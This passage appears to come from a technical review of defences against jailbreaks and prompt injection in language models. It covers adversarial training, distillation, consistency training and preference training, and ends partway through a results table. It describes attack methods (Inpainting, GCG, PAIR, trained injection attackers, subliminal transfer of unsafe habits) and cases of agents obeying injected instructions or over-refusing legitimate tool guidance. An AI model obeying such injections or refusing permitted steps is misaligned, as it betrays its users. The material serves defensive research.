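In an ablation on Llama, Hu and colleagues varied the number of generated prompts per behaviour. Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% with one prompt to 22% with 16, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%. In the main results, the success rate with 16 prompts was 32%, with 46.4% compliance. The lower compliance in the ablation may explain the difference.

The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Inpainting succeeded 61% of the time after training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 generated prompts, more often than after training on a single effective prompt. Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the part of natural language that tends to produce harmful answers. But their filter keeps the prompts that work on the model being trained, and ineffective prompts may be garbled or unrelated to the harmful answer.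 The result therefore shows that effective attacks make better training data, which would be expected even if the generator represented natural language poorly.

Another version was trained on the generated prompts without the inner attack. Inpainting succeeded against it 23% of the time, compared with 32% against full DAT, and the model complied with 53.6% of XSTest's prompts. But best-of-N still succeeded 88% of the time and GCG 20%. The generated prompts and the perturbations evidently protect against different attacks, so both are needed to keep the worst-case success rate low.

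### How far the gain carries over

Inpainting, the hardest attack in the test, uses the same method that produced DAT's training prompts, so the DAT model was trained on this kind of attack and the other models were not. It has not simply memorised the answers, because the test behaviours come from a different collection.

Most of DAT's advantage disappears when the Inpainting attack is excluded. The worst-case rate over the other four attacks is at least the highest of their individual rates and at most their sum. On Llama, this puts it between 8% and 18% for DAT, 13% and 17% for CAT, and 4% and 10% for MixAT, so DAT is not clearly better than CAT and may be worse than MixAT. On Qwen, the range is 5% to 8% for DAT, 14% to 34% for CAT, and 5% to 7% for MixAT. There DAT clearly beats CAT, roughly matches MixAT, and over-refuses less than MixAT.

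PAIR is the best test of reworded requests in this comparison because it uses a different model to rewrite them. On Llama, its success rate fell from 13% with CAT to 8% with DAT, but with 100 behaviours that difference could be chance. On Qwen, it fell from 14% to zero. Some of that improvement may come from a stronger inner attack, since the published settings give DAT 40 steps on Qwen and CAT 20. PAIR had just 20 attempts per behaviour, so its low success rates are weaker evidence of resistance to a persistent attacker.

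Inpainting still exposes a weakness in the earlier defences, since it elicited at least 75% of the harmful behaviours from models protected by each of them. Its prompts also worked on other models more often than those from GCG or best-of-N, which is consistent with the claim that they exploit something the models share. But Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated requests, even though failures on these motivated their method. Without such tests, we can conclude at most that DAT covers prompts like those its generator writes.

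Hu and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL term and the number of attack steps, and found that DAT gave a better trade-off than CAT or MixAT throughout. They measured robustness in that experiment only with Inpainting, so it doesn't show whether the robustness transfers either.

### Simulating unseen attacks inside the model

Chen and colleagues found a similar coverage problem in defences that steer a model's activations towards refusal while it runs. They trained one such defence, AlphaSteer, for Mistral 7B on GCG and two other kinds of attack. Under PAIR, which was not in the training data, the replies had an average harmfulness score of 35.7%. When the training data included PAIR and two further kinds of attack, the score fell to 7.8%.

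Their own remedy generates activations, whereas DAT generates prompts. It starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, and needs no jailbreak prompts for training. The inner step looks for directions in which to shift these activations by a fixed amount, so that the shift changes the model's later activations consistently across prompts and is hard for the current defence to correct. The outer step trains a small network to push the shifted activations back towards refusal while leaving those of harmless requests almost unchanged. This network corrects the language model's activations during use, without changing the model's weights.

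On Llama 3 8B, the average harmfulness score over six attacks was 4.0%, compared with 3.9% for circuit breakers and 5.1% for latent adversarial training. The model wrongly refused 16.6% of OR-Bench's borderline questions, far fewer than with either of the other defences. However, Chen and colleagues took 500 of their training examples from OR-Bench, so this figure may be too favourable for the same reason as circuit breakers' XSTest score. They also attacked the defended Mistral model with a version of GCG designed to get around the steering, which raised the harmfulness score from 7.1% to 15.5%, compared with 63.3% for the undefended model. Because they did not test Inpainting or DAT, their results do not show which method covers unseen requests better.

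A defence may not always need training on many kinds of attack prompt. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, with an over-refusal rate of 10.32%. Adding GCG attacks and human-written jailbreaks to the training data changed these figures only to 96.58% and 10.08%. However, the averages could hide a serious weakness. If they covered ten equally weighted attacks, for instance, one attack could succeed about 36% of the time while the model rejected all the others.

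## Whether a distilled student keeps its teacher's robustness

Most students are smaller than their teachers, unlike the second network in defensive distillation. A student can match its teacher on ordinary inputs and still be much easier to fool. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) describes distillation as a lossy projection, because training compares the two models only on certain outputs for certain inputs and leaves everything else unconstrained. In one of its examples, distilled models of program code maintained their conventional accuracy, but under attack their performance dropped by up to 285% more than their teachers'.

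### Matching the teacher under attack

Write $p^{\text{tea}}(x)$ and $p^{\text{stu}}(x)$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give on input $x$ at temperature $T$, and $y$ for the correct label. The ordinary distillation loss is

$$\alpha T^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{\text{tea}}(x)\,\|\,p^{\text{stu}}(x)\big)-(1-\alpha)\log p^{\text{stu}}_y(x).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between copying the teacher and learning the correct label. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that come from dividing the logits by $T$.

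Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, changed one term of this loss for image classifiers. The student now receives an attacked input, while the teacher still receives the original:

$$\alpha T^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{\text{tea}}(x)\,\|\,p^{\text{stu}}(x+\delta)\big)-(1-\alpha)\log p^{\text{stu}}_y(x).$$

The perturbation $\delta$ comes from an attack on the student's current weights, as in adversarial training. Suppose a teacher assigns a news article a 90% probability of being Sports and 10% of being World. If the student assigns the same probabilities, the KL divergence is zero, and ordinary distillation on this article no longer updates the student. If inserting one word changes the student's probabilities to 40% and 60%, the divergence in the robust loss is 0.55, so training continues to update the student.

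The table shows accuracy under attack for a small student network, MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a harder data set with 100 classes. All the teachers had some form of adversarial training.

| Data set and teacher | Teacher | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, robust distillation | Student, adversarial training without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 44.5% | 38.2% | 50.2% | 46.9% |
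| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 56.6% | 21.7% | 50.4% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 28.4% | 1.3% | 27.6% | 22.8% |

Ordinary distillation passed on most of ResNet18's robustness but much less of the stronger WideResNet's, and almost none on CIFAR-100. Even with ResNet18 as the teacher, giving the correct labels just 5% of the weight in the training loss cut the student's accuracy under attack from 38.2% to 9.7%.

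Robust distillation worked in all three cases, though much of the benefit came from the attacks rather than the teacher. With a ResNet18 teacher that had no adversarial training, the student still reached 44.6%. The method takes as long as adversarial training, about 41 hours in these experiments, compared with 5 hours for ordinary distillation.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer an explanation of why a more robust model can be a worse teacher. The student cannot learn to classify some training examples robustly. If the teacher is confident about them, the student memorises noise to match it, and this noise eventually outweighs what the student had learned. A teacher that is uncertain about those examples harms the student less, so Lee and Chung suggest choosing teachers by their uncertainty on such examples. *How and When Adversarial Robustness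 Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) proposes another remedy for image models, aligning the student's input gradients with the teacher's.

The robust loss can be used on text without changes because it compares only output probabilities. The teacher processes only the original input, so a developer can compute and store its outputs once, and can perturb the student's embeddings even if the teacher's are different. As in adversarial training, the difficulty is choosing attacks that leave the correct answer unchanged.

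### Smaller versions of BERT

In early tests on text, students distilled from BERT were less robust than BERT itself. In *RoSearch* (2021), Guo, Yang and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT and two of its students on short film-review excerpts. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 12.4%. AdaBERT, a convolutional student, fell from 89.0% to 7.1%, and PKD, a shallower transformer, from 90.7% to 6.2%. The attack also needed fewer queries against the students (113 and 121, compared with 169 for BERT) and changed fewer words.

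BERT's students AdaBERT and PKD correctly classified 53.7% and 56.4%, respectively, of the texts that had fooled BERT. A developer who tested them only with attacks made against BERT would therefore have greatly overestimated their resistance.

Guo and colleagues then tried to make the students more robust. Fine-tuning AdaBERT on attacked texts raised its accuracy under attack to 22.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews to 73.4%. The same fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy under attack to 21.3% with almost no loss on ordinary reviews. Replacing the teacher with an adversarially trained BERT raised the student's accuracy under attack only from 7.1% to 7.3%, or to 7.9% when the distillation data also included attacked texts. This is a weak test of whether students inherit robustness, since even an adversarially trained BERT had little.

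Changing the student's architecture had a larger effect. An automatic search that scored candidates on accuracy, size and accuracy under attack found students that kept 45.8% to 47.8% accuracy under attack, depending on the data set. Because the search selects for accuracy under attack, the fairest test of these students would be an attack that the search did not use.

*Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared distillation with other ways of compressing BERT. It used MNLI, a data set with the same kind of sentence-reasoning task as SNLI, and again attacked the models with TextFooler.

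| Model | Layers | Accuracy | Under attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (teacher) | 12 | 84.5% | 8.1% | 89.6 |
| First six layers, trained on labels | 6 | 81.1% | 4.4% | 78.0 |
| First six layers, KL distillation | 6 | 81.1% | 6.2% | 80.1 |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 82.4% | 5.9% | 80.8 |
| TinyBERT | 6 | 82.7% | 6.7% | 82.1 |
| PKD | 6 | 81.3% | 6.4% | 81.9 |
| Layers gradually replaced | 6 | 81.8% | 8.3% | 89.7 |
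| Attention heads removed | 12 | 80.9% | 9.1% | 90.5 |
| 8-bit weights, during training | 12 | 83.4% | 6.8% | 82.7 |
| 8-bit weights, after training | 12 | 80.7% | 40.2% | 91.6 |

The distilled students all did worse than BERT under attack, but the six-layer model trained on labels alone did worse still. This suggests that the smaller size reduces robustness and that distillation recovers a little of it. Imitating BERT closely didn't guarantee robustness. Among the six-layer models, the one trained by gradual layer replacement had the probabilities furthest from BERT's, yet it was harder to fool than the one trained purely on KL divergence, which had the closest.

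Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training, which gave 40.2%, looks like a defence that takes little compute. Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. It might also hide the small changes in confidence that TextFooler follows, much as the enlarged logits did in Raina and colleagues' experiments. Testing the rounded model on texts that fooled the unrounded one would help to show whether it does. The gain disappeared when training continued after the rounding, with the figure falling to 7.1%.

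### Distilling refusals in ten languages

A student distilled from a chat model can become less safe even when every training example is a safe answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to teach student models to refuse harmful requests in languages that ordinary safety training tends to neglect. The teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, whose logits users cannot see, so the students had to learn from its written answers.

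The students, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, were trained with LoRA for two passes over o1-mini's answers to 28,190 prompts from XSafety. These prompts are in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Arabic, Russian, Bengali and Hindi. The test set, MultiJail, has 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which are absent from XSafety. GPT-4o judged each answer safe, unsafe or invalid.

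The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The table gives each student's rate of unsafe answers and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Simple" refers to a later attempt at a repair that used only plain refusals as training data.

| Student | Unsafe: before | All answers | Simple | Maths: before | All answers | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
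| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

Repeated runs confirmed the rises for Gemma and Qwen. Llama's rise could have been due to chance, though the model gave fewer safe answers and more invalid ones. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar result (19.8%). Larger students also got worse, by 8.4 points for Llama 2 13B, 6.8 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 for Qwen3 14B.

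The rises occurred in more than one group of languages. Gemma's rate went up by 14 points for Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and by about 18 for the less widely used languages. In Swahili and Javanese, which XSafety lacks, Qwen's share of invalid answers fell by about 10 points and its share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount, so it had become more fluent but no safer. Llama's share of unsafe answers in these two languages fell by about three points.

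Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that reinforce each other:

- Many of o1-mini's answers are safe but detailed, for example when they discuss violent history or steer through a role-play. Such borderline answers may blur the student's sense of what to refuse. An automatic judge put 33.1% of the answers in this group and 57.2% among simple refusals.
- The student may magnify weaknesses that are rare in the teacher.
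- Narrow training may overwrite what the student already knew, including its earlier safety training.

The explanation based on borderline answers has the best support, because training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start and roughly halved Gemma's unsafe rate. But that change also removed over 40% of the data, and a control that removed as many examples at random would show how much the choice of examples mattered. Although the lower maths scores are evidence of forgetting, they stayed low after the change while safety improved, so losses in maths ability and safety don't simply go together. No experiment separately tested whether distillation magnifies the teacher's weaknesses. The tests also didn't measure over-refusal, an obvious risk for a model trained only on short refusals.

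### Harmless data can weaken refusals too

Access to the teacher's probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller ones that already had safety training. They used 15,000 harmless instructions and a loss that gave equal weight to the teacher's probabilities and the reference answers. They trained one version with each model's chat template, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and another with plain text, then tested both with the chat template. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another collection of harmful requests.

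| Student | SORRY-Bench: before | Plain text | Chat template | HarmBench: before | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Plain text did less harm in every case, but the students learned less from it. Llama's instruction-following score rose from 19.8 to 24.8 with plain text and to 29.0 with the template.

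The damage seems to depend on the combination of teacher and student formats, though Budathoki and colleagues attribute it mainly to the format the student receives. Llama's rate on HarmBench rose sharply when both models had the template or neither did, but was 13.4% when only the student had it and 11.4% when only the teacher did. A student may learn little of anything from a teacher that reads a different format, and usefulness scores for the mixed settings would show whether that is so. Distillation is also not always the cause, since training Qwen on the same data without a teacher raised its HarmBench rate to 31.9%, slightly more than distillation did.

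Filtering the training data may not stop a student from learning an unsafe teacher's habits. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe habits passed from one software agent to another through filtered data. In one setting the student's rate of unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 points, although results varied widely between runs. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed close to the baseline, so an ordinary capability test would have missed the change. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) also warns that harmless-looking data can make a student less safe, and recommends adversarial tests, especially when teacher and student share a base architecture.

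### Distilled reasoning models

The best-known students of this kind are the six that DeepSeek made from Qwen and Llama models, using its reasoning model R1 as the teacher. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models on five collections of harmful requests, with and without added attacks. The R1 students were consistently less safe than the models they were made from, and as a family they ranked among the three most vulnerable.

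The scoring somewhat disadvantages models that reason before answering, because they produce more text and a reply counts as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contains harmful content. But the three safest models in the study all reason before answering, so reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Developers can also distil reasoning about safety. In deliberative alignment, the teacher is a reasoning model that reads a safety policy, thinks through a request and answers it. The student then trains on the reasoning and the answer, without seeing the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers wrote safer training answers, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Students also lost much of their general performance when the teacher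 was small. Qwen2.5 14B lost 48% to 57% after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

Many of the requests that drew an unsafe answer also drew safe ones in more than half of eight attempts. This leaves room for improvement, but an attacker can also repeat a request until it draws an unsafe answer. The unsafe answers tended to be those for which the student's token probabilities had changed least from their original values, so Pathmanathan and Huang attribute them to the student's original behaviour rather than to the teacher. To reduce them, they generate eight answers and keep the one whose activations least resemble the original model's. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, but it requires eight times as much generation and reduced performance on mathematics and general knowledge by 8% to 11%.

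### Jailbreaks that work on both models

Distillation can also make the teacher easier to attack. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 open models and found that a strong jailbreak for one model is more likely to work on another if the two represent ordinary prompts similarly. To measure similarity, they listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model, then divided the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one.

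They then trained three students on the answers that teachers from other model families gave to 52,000 harmless prompts. The largest gain in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59 on average. After distillation, jailbreaks that worked on the student succeeded more often on the teacher in all three pairs, although the training data contained none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

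Angell and colleagues conclude that resistance trained into the weights is not enough, and recommend separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. A developer who plans to publish a small student distilled from a private model also has a reason to test jailbreaks that work on the student against the teacher before releasing the student.

### A working order for robust distillation

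1. Attack the teacher as well as testing it on plain requests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave unsafe responses 25.2% of the time on the original test questions and 85.9% of the time on jailbreak versions. Since a safer teacher doesn't always produce a safer student, short trial runs with several teachers are worth their cost.

2. Choose the data. For safety training, start with clear refusals, add borderline answers only if tests show that they help, and keep harmless requests in the mix to limit over-refusal. When the data are ordinary tasks, add refusals that the student wrote before training, as Angell and colleagues did to preserve its safeguards. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, go further and do without a teacher. They steer the student towards refusing, let it write its own safety reasoning, and keep the answers that a separate safety model accepts. Such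 answers stay close to what the student would write anyway, so training on them changes its other behaviour less. The method made R1's students and Qwen3 models substantially safer while keeping their reasoning competitive.

3. Include attacked inputs, made against the student as it trains. The evidence for this step comes mainly from images, and in Guo and colleagues' test on BERT, adding attacked texts to the distillation data gained less than one point. It therefore needs a control in which the same student has adversarial training without a teacher. If the control does as well, the teacher is adding nothing to robustness.

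4. Attack the finished student afresh, and compare it with both the teacher and the student before distillation. Comparing it only with the teacher would miss a case like Gemma's, in which the student started out nearly as safe as o1-mini and ended up four times as likely to give an unsafe answer. Wang suggests publishing the outcome as a "Distillation Loss Statement", which lists what the student kept, what it lost and why the losses are acceptable for its intended use.

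## Teaching a model to answer attacked inputs as it answers clean ones

In robust distillation, the teacher sees the original input while the student sees an attacked version. The teacher can be a frozen copy of the student. If a chat model summarises an ordinary web page well, its summary is also the right answer for the same page with an injection in it, so the developer needs no second model or human-written answers. Researchers first used this kind of self-distillation against biased reasoning, then against jailbreaks, and in 2026 against prompt injections.

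### The procedure and its loss

1. Take an ordinary input $x$ and add a jailbreak or an injection to make an attacked version $\tilde{x}$.
2. Give $x$ to the frozen copy and record its probabilities for each token of an answer.
3. Give $\tilde{x}$ to the copy in training, along with the same answer up to that token, and compute its probabilities.
4. Update the copy in training to bring its probabilities closer to the frozen copy's.

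If $p_0$ stands for the frozen copy, $p_\theta$ for the copy in training and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde{x},\,y_{<t})\big).$$

Suppose the next token can begin either the user's task or the injected one. The teacher, whose input doesn't contain the injection, assigns these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the student assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. At first, the loss comes entirely from tokens where the attack changes the model's prediction.

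The outer step closely resembles that of adversarial training, but there is usually no inner search for attacks. The attacks come from templates or from a language model, and they don't adapt to the student's current weights. Any resistance to searched attacks therefore has to carry over from training on simpler ones.

### Consistency training on outputs and activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of the idea on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from Google. The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and one pass of training then teaches it to give the same answer to the attacked prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss, which for one attacked prompt is

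$$L_{\text{BCT}}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x}),\qquad y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x).$$

This replaces the teacher's full probabilities with the tokens it happened to write. In the example above, if the teacher wrote the token for the user's task, the loss would start at 1.61. It would keep falling until the student gave that token 100%, although the teacher gave it only 90%.

The second version, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the residual stream. It minimises the average squared distance

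$$L_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x})-h_{0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$. Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They overwrote Gemma 2 2B's activations on attacked prompts with those from the clean prompts. The model then resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer achieved only 65%.

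Training on every token of the prompt made the model behave erratically, so ACT compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. This restriction limits ACT against jailbreaks that append text, since the two prompts may then share only the final marker. ACT still made such attacks succeed less often.

Irpan and colleagues tested both versions against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In the attacked prompts, the user expressed a preference for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little, going from 86.0% to 89.2% after BCT and 86.7% after ACT. Its accuracy on unmodified questions fell by 1.2 points with BCT and 2.5 with ACT, while Gemma's rose slightly.

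The jailbreak examples were HarmBench requests placed inside role-plays, long lists of harmless requests, and other wrappers. Each model's set included only cases in which that model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table gives attack success rates on two collections of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, and compliance with harmless prompts from XSTest and WildJailbreak. The comparison methods are training on refusals written by an older model and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

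| Model and training | ClearHarm | WildGuardTest | XSTest compliance | WildJailbreak compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Older model's answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 86.0% | 76.2% |
| ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
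| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT, but on Gemini it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks. This was partly because every training example ended in a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless requests would fix this, though they didn't test it. A natural way to do so would be to put harmless requests in the same wrappers and pair them with the model's usual answers. The researchers also chose each model's settings by a score that weighs safety and helpfulness equally, and some milder settings reduced helpfulness less.

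The model's own answers should also make better training data than old ones, which may reflect outdated rules or a weaker model. The evidence is mixed. In the sycophancy experiment, training Gemini on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. But in the jailbreak experiment, refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash preserved more compliance than the model's own refusals did. Gemini 2.0 Flash is only one generation older, which may be too small a gap to do harm.

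ACT and BCT seem to change the model in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the activations for clean and attacked prompts moved further apart, while ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. Using both on Gemini gave an average attack success rate of 6.6%, no better than the 5.7% from BCT alone. BCT is easier to add to an existing training process because it doesn't need access to activations.

### Preference training against prompt injections

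Self-distillation suits prompt injections better than jailbreaks in one respect, because it trains the student to give helpful answers as well as to resist the attack. The student learns to match the answer to the clean input, which is a complete, useful reply when the attack was an injection in a document, but a refusal when it was a jailbreak applied to a harmful request.

The main earlier method is SecAlign, which uses DPO. Its successor, Meta SecAlign, gives untrusted text a message type of its own and places injections before or after the real data at random. For each attacked input $\tilde{x}$, the preferred answer $y^+$ is the undefended model's reply to the clean input, and the rejected answer $y^-$ is its reply to the injected instruction alone. The loss is

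$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid\tilde{x})}{p_0(y^+\mid\tilde{x})}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid\tilde{x})}{p_0(y^-\mid\tilde{x})}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose both start at −20. If training lowers the preferred answer to −21 and the rejected one to −25, the bracket rises from 0 to 4 and the loss falls, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, derive the conditions for a small training step to have this effect: the two answers' gradients must point in sufficiently similar directions, and the rejected answer's gradient must be longer.

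Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, also point out that a preference between whole answers doesn't identify which part of an answer went wrong. This is a weakness because a model often answers the user and then obeys the injection, so only part of its answer is wrong. In one of their examples, the user asks about biodiversity, and the injection asks for an extra sentence about the season after autumn. A model trained with Meta SecAlign explained biodiversity correctly and then added the sentence about winter.

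### SecOPD: scoring the student's own answers

SecOPD stands for Secure On-Policy Distillation. "On-policy" means that the student writes the answers it trains on. It reads the attacked input and writes a reply $z$, including any reasoning. The frozen teacher then reads the clean input and the student's reply, and scores each token:

$$A_t=\log p_0(z_t\mid x,\,z_{<t})-\log p_\theta(z_t\mid\tilde{x},\,z_{<t}).$$

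Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely. With the earlier probabilities, a token that begins the injected task scores ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08, and one that begins the user's task scores ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50. The student begins the injected task 80% of the time, so the average score is −1.36. This is the negative of the KL divergence with the student as the reference, which is 1.36 nats, compared with 1.15 nats when the teacher is the reference.

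Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6 27B, an open model, on 19,000 examples from Cleaned Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Most injections were plain instructions at the start or end of the data, and a smaller share imitated the markers that separate messages. They also trained the same model with Meta SecAlign and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a judge model rewards whole answers that ignore the injection.

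The main test was SEP, in which each injection contains a request that should make the model output a telltale word. The fixed test applies six standard attacks to each example and counts a success if any of them works. In the basic adaptive test, the injections imitate the model's own message markers. The strongest attack, PISmith, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections against one target. Peng and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each defended model and gave it ten attempts on each of 1,024 examples.

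They also used AgentDojo, which gives an agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and team messaging, and puts injections in the tool outputs. Its attack is fixed. The last row is the average of seven tests of usefulness without attacks.

| | Undefended | Meta SecAlign | GRPO | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, SEP, fixed | 99.4% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| Attack success, SEP, basic adaptive | 99.0% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
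| Attack success, SEP, PISmith | 97.9% | 94.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 26.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 92.8% | 92.8% | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | 74.0% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Average usefulness | 88.1% | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.1% |

The most important result comes from PISmith, which trains an attacker to break the defended model. Meta SecAlign looked fairly safe under the fixed attacks but gave almost no protection against this trained attacker. SecOPD cut the attacker's success rate by about 90% without lowering average usefulness.

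The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of scoring each token. GRPO's training data contained more attacks that imitate message markers. On attacked inputs, its reward depended on ignoring the injection, not on how well the model did the user's task. A KL penalty discouraged drift from the original model, but only on the half of the examples without an injection. So some of the difference may come from what GRPO rewarded rather than from its use of a single score for each answer.

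The headline comparison of 4.7% with 5.5% makes the tool-use results look better than they are. Under attack, the SecOPD model completed 11 percentage points fewer tasks than the Meta SecAlign model. In team messaging, the SecOPD model completed only 50.5% of tasks, and 24.8% of attacks succeeded. The agents also received the user's request again during the task, which is a simple defence, so these rates don't measure the effect of training alone.

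Peng and colleagues note that because the teacher never sees an injection, the student learns to reason as if there were none. A monitor that looks for signs of an attack in the student's reasoning would then find fewer.

### RAISED: agents that still follow legitimate guidance

An agent has to follow some of the instructions in tool outputs. For example, if a user asks for a password change, the service may reply that the agent must first read a code from an email. In this situation, the undefended Gemma 4 12B read the code and finished the task, but a model with defensive training stopped and asked the user for the code.

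Dhouib and colleagues found similar failures in seven tasks without injections. Gemma completed all seven before defensive training, none after fine-tuning on fixed answers, and three after training with SecAlign++, the paper's name for Meta SecAlign's recipe. They chose the tasks to illustrate the problem, so the counts don't show how common it is. A plausible cause is that training penalised the model for following instructions in tool outputs and included few cases where following them was right.

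RAISED supplies those cases. A frozen copy of the model does all the preparation, in separate calls:

1. It writes a small simulated environment with data, working tools, a user's request and a test of success.
2. It solves the task with those tools. The developer's software keeps the recording only if the task passes its test.
3. It writes injections for some of the tool outputs without seeing the user's request.
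4. It supplies its token probabilities at each step of the clean recording.

The student then trains on 10,000 of these recordings, about half of which contain injections. The loss at each token the model wrote is the KL divergence from the teacher's clean probabilities, as in the formula at the start of this section. On clean recordings, the same loss keeps the student close to its original behaviour.

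Many tasks require the agent to act on information that appears only in a tool output. For example, an error message may name the correct record, or an output may show that an apparently finished action needs another step. In some tasks, the legitimate guidance is worded like an injection, so the student can't identify injections by tone alone. When an injection needs an extra tool to succeed, the clean version includes that tool too, so its presence doesn't reveal the attack.

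The table compares RAISED with SecAlign++ on three open models. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with longer tasks, some of which require the model to follow helpful instructions from third parties. "Clean" is the percentage of user tasks completed without an injection, "attacked" is the percentage completed with one, and "success" is the attack success rate.

| Model and training | AgentDojo: clean | Attacked | Success | AgentDyn: clean | Attacked | Success |
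|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, before | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
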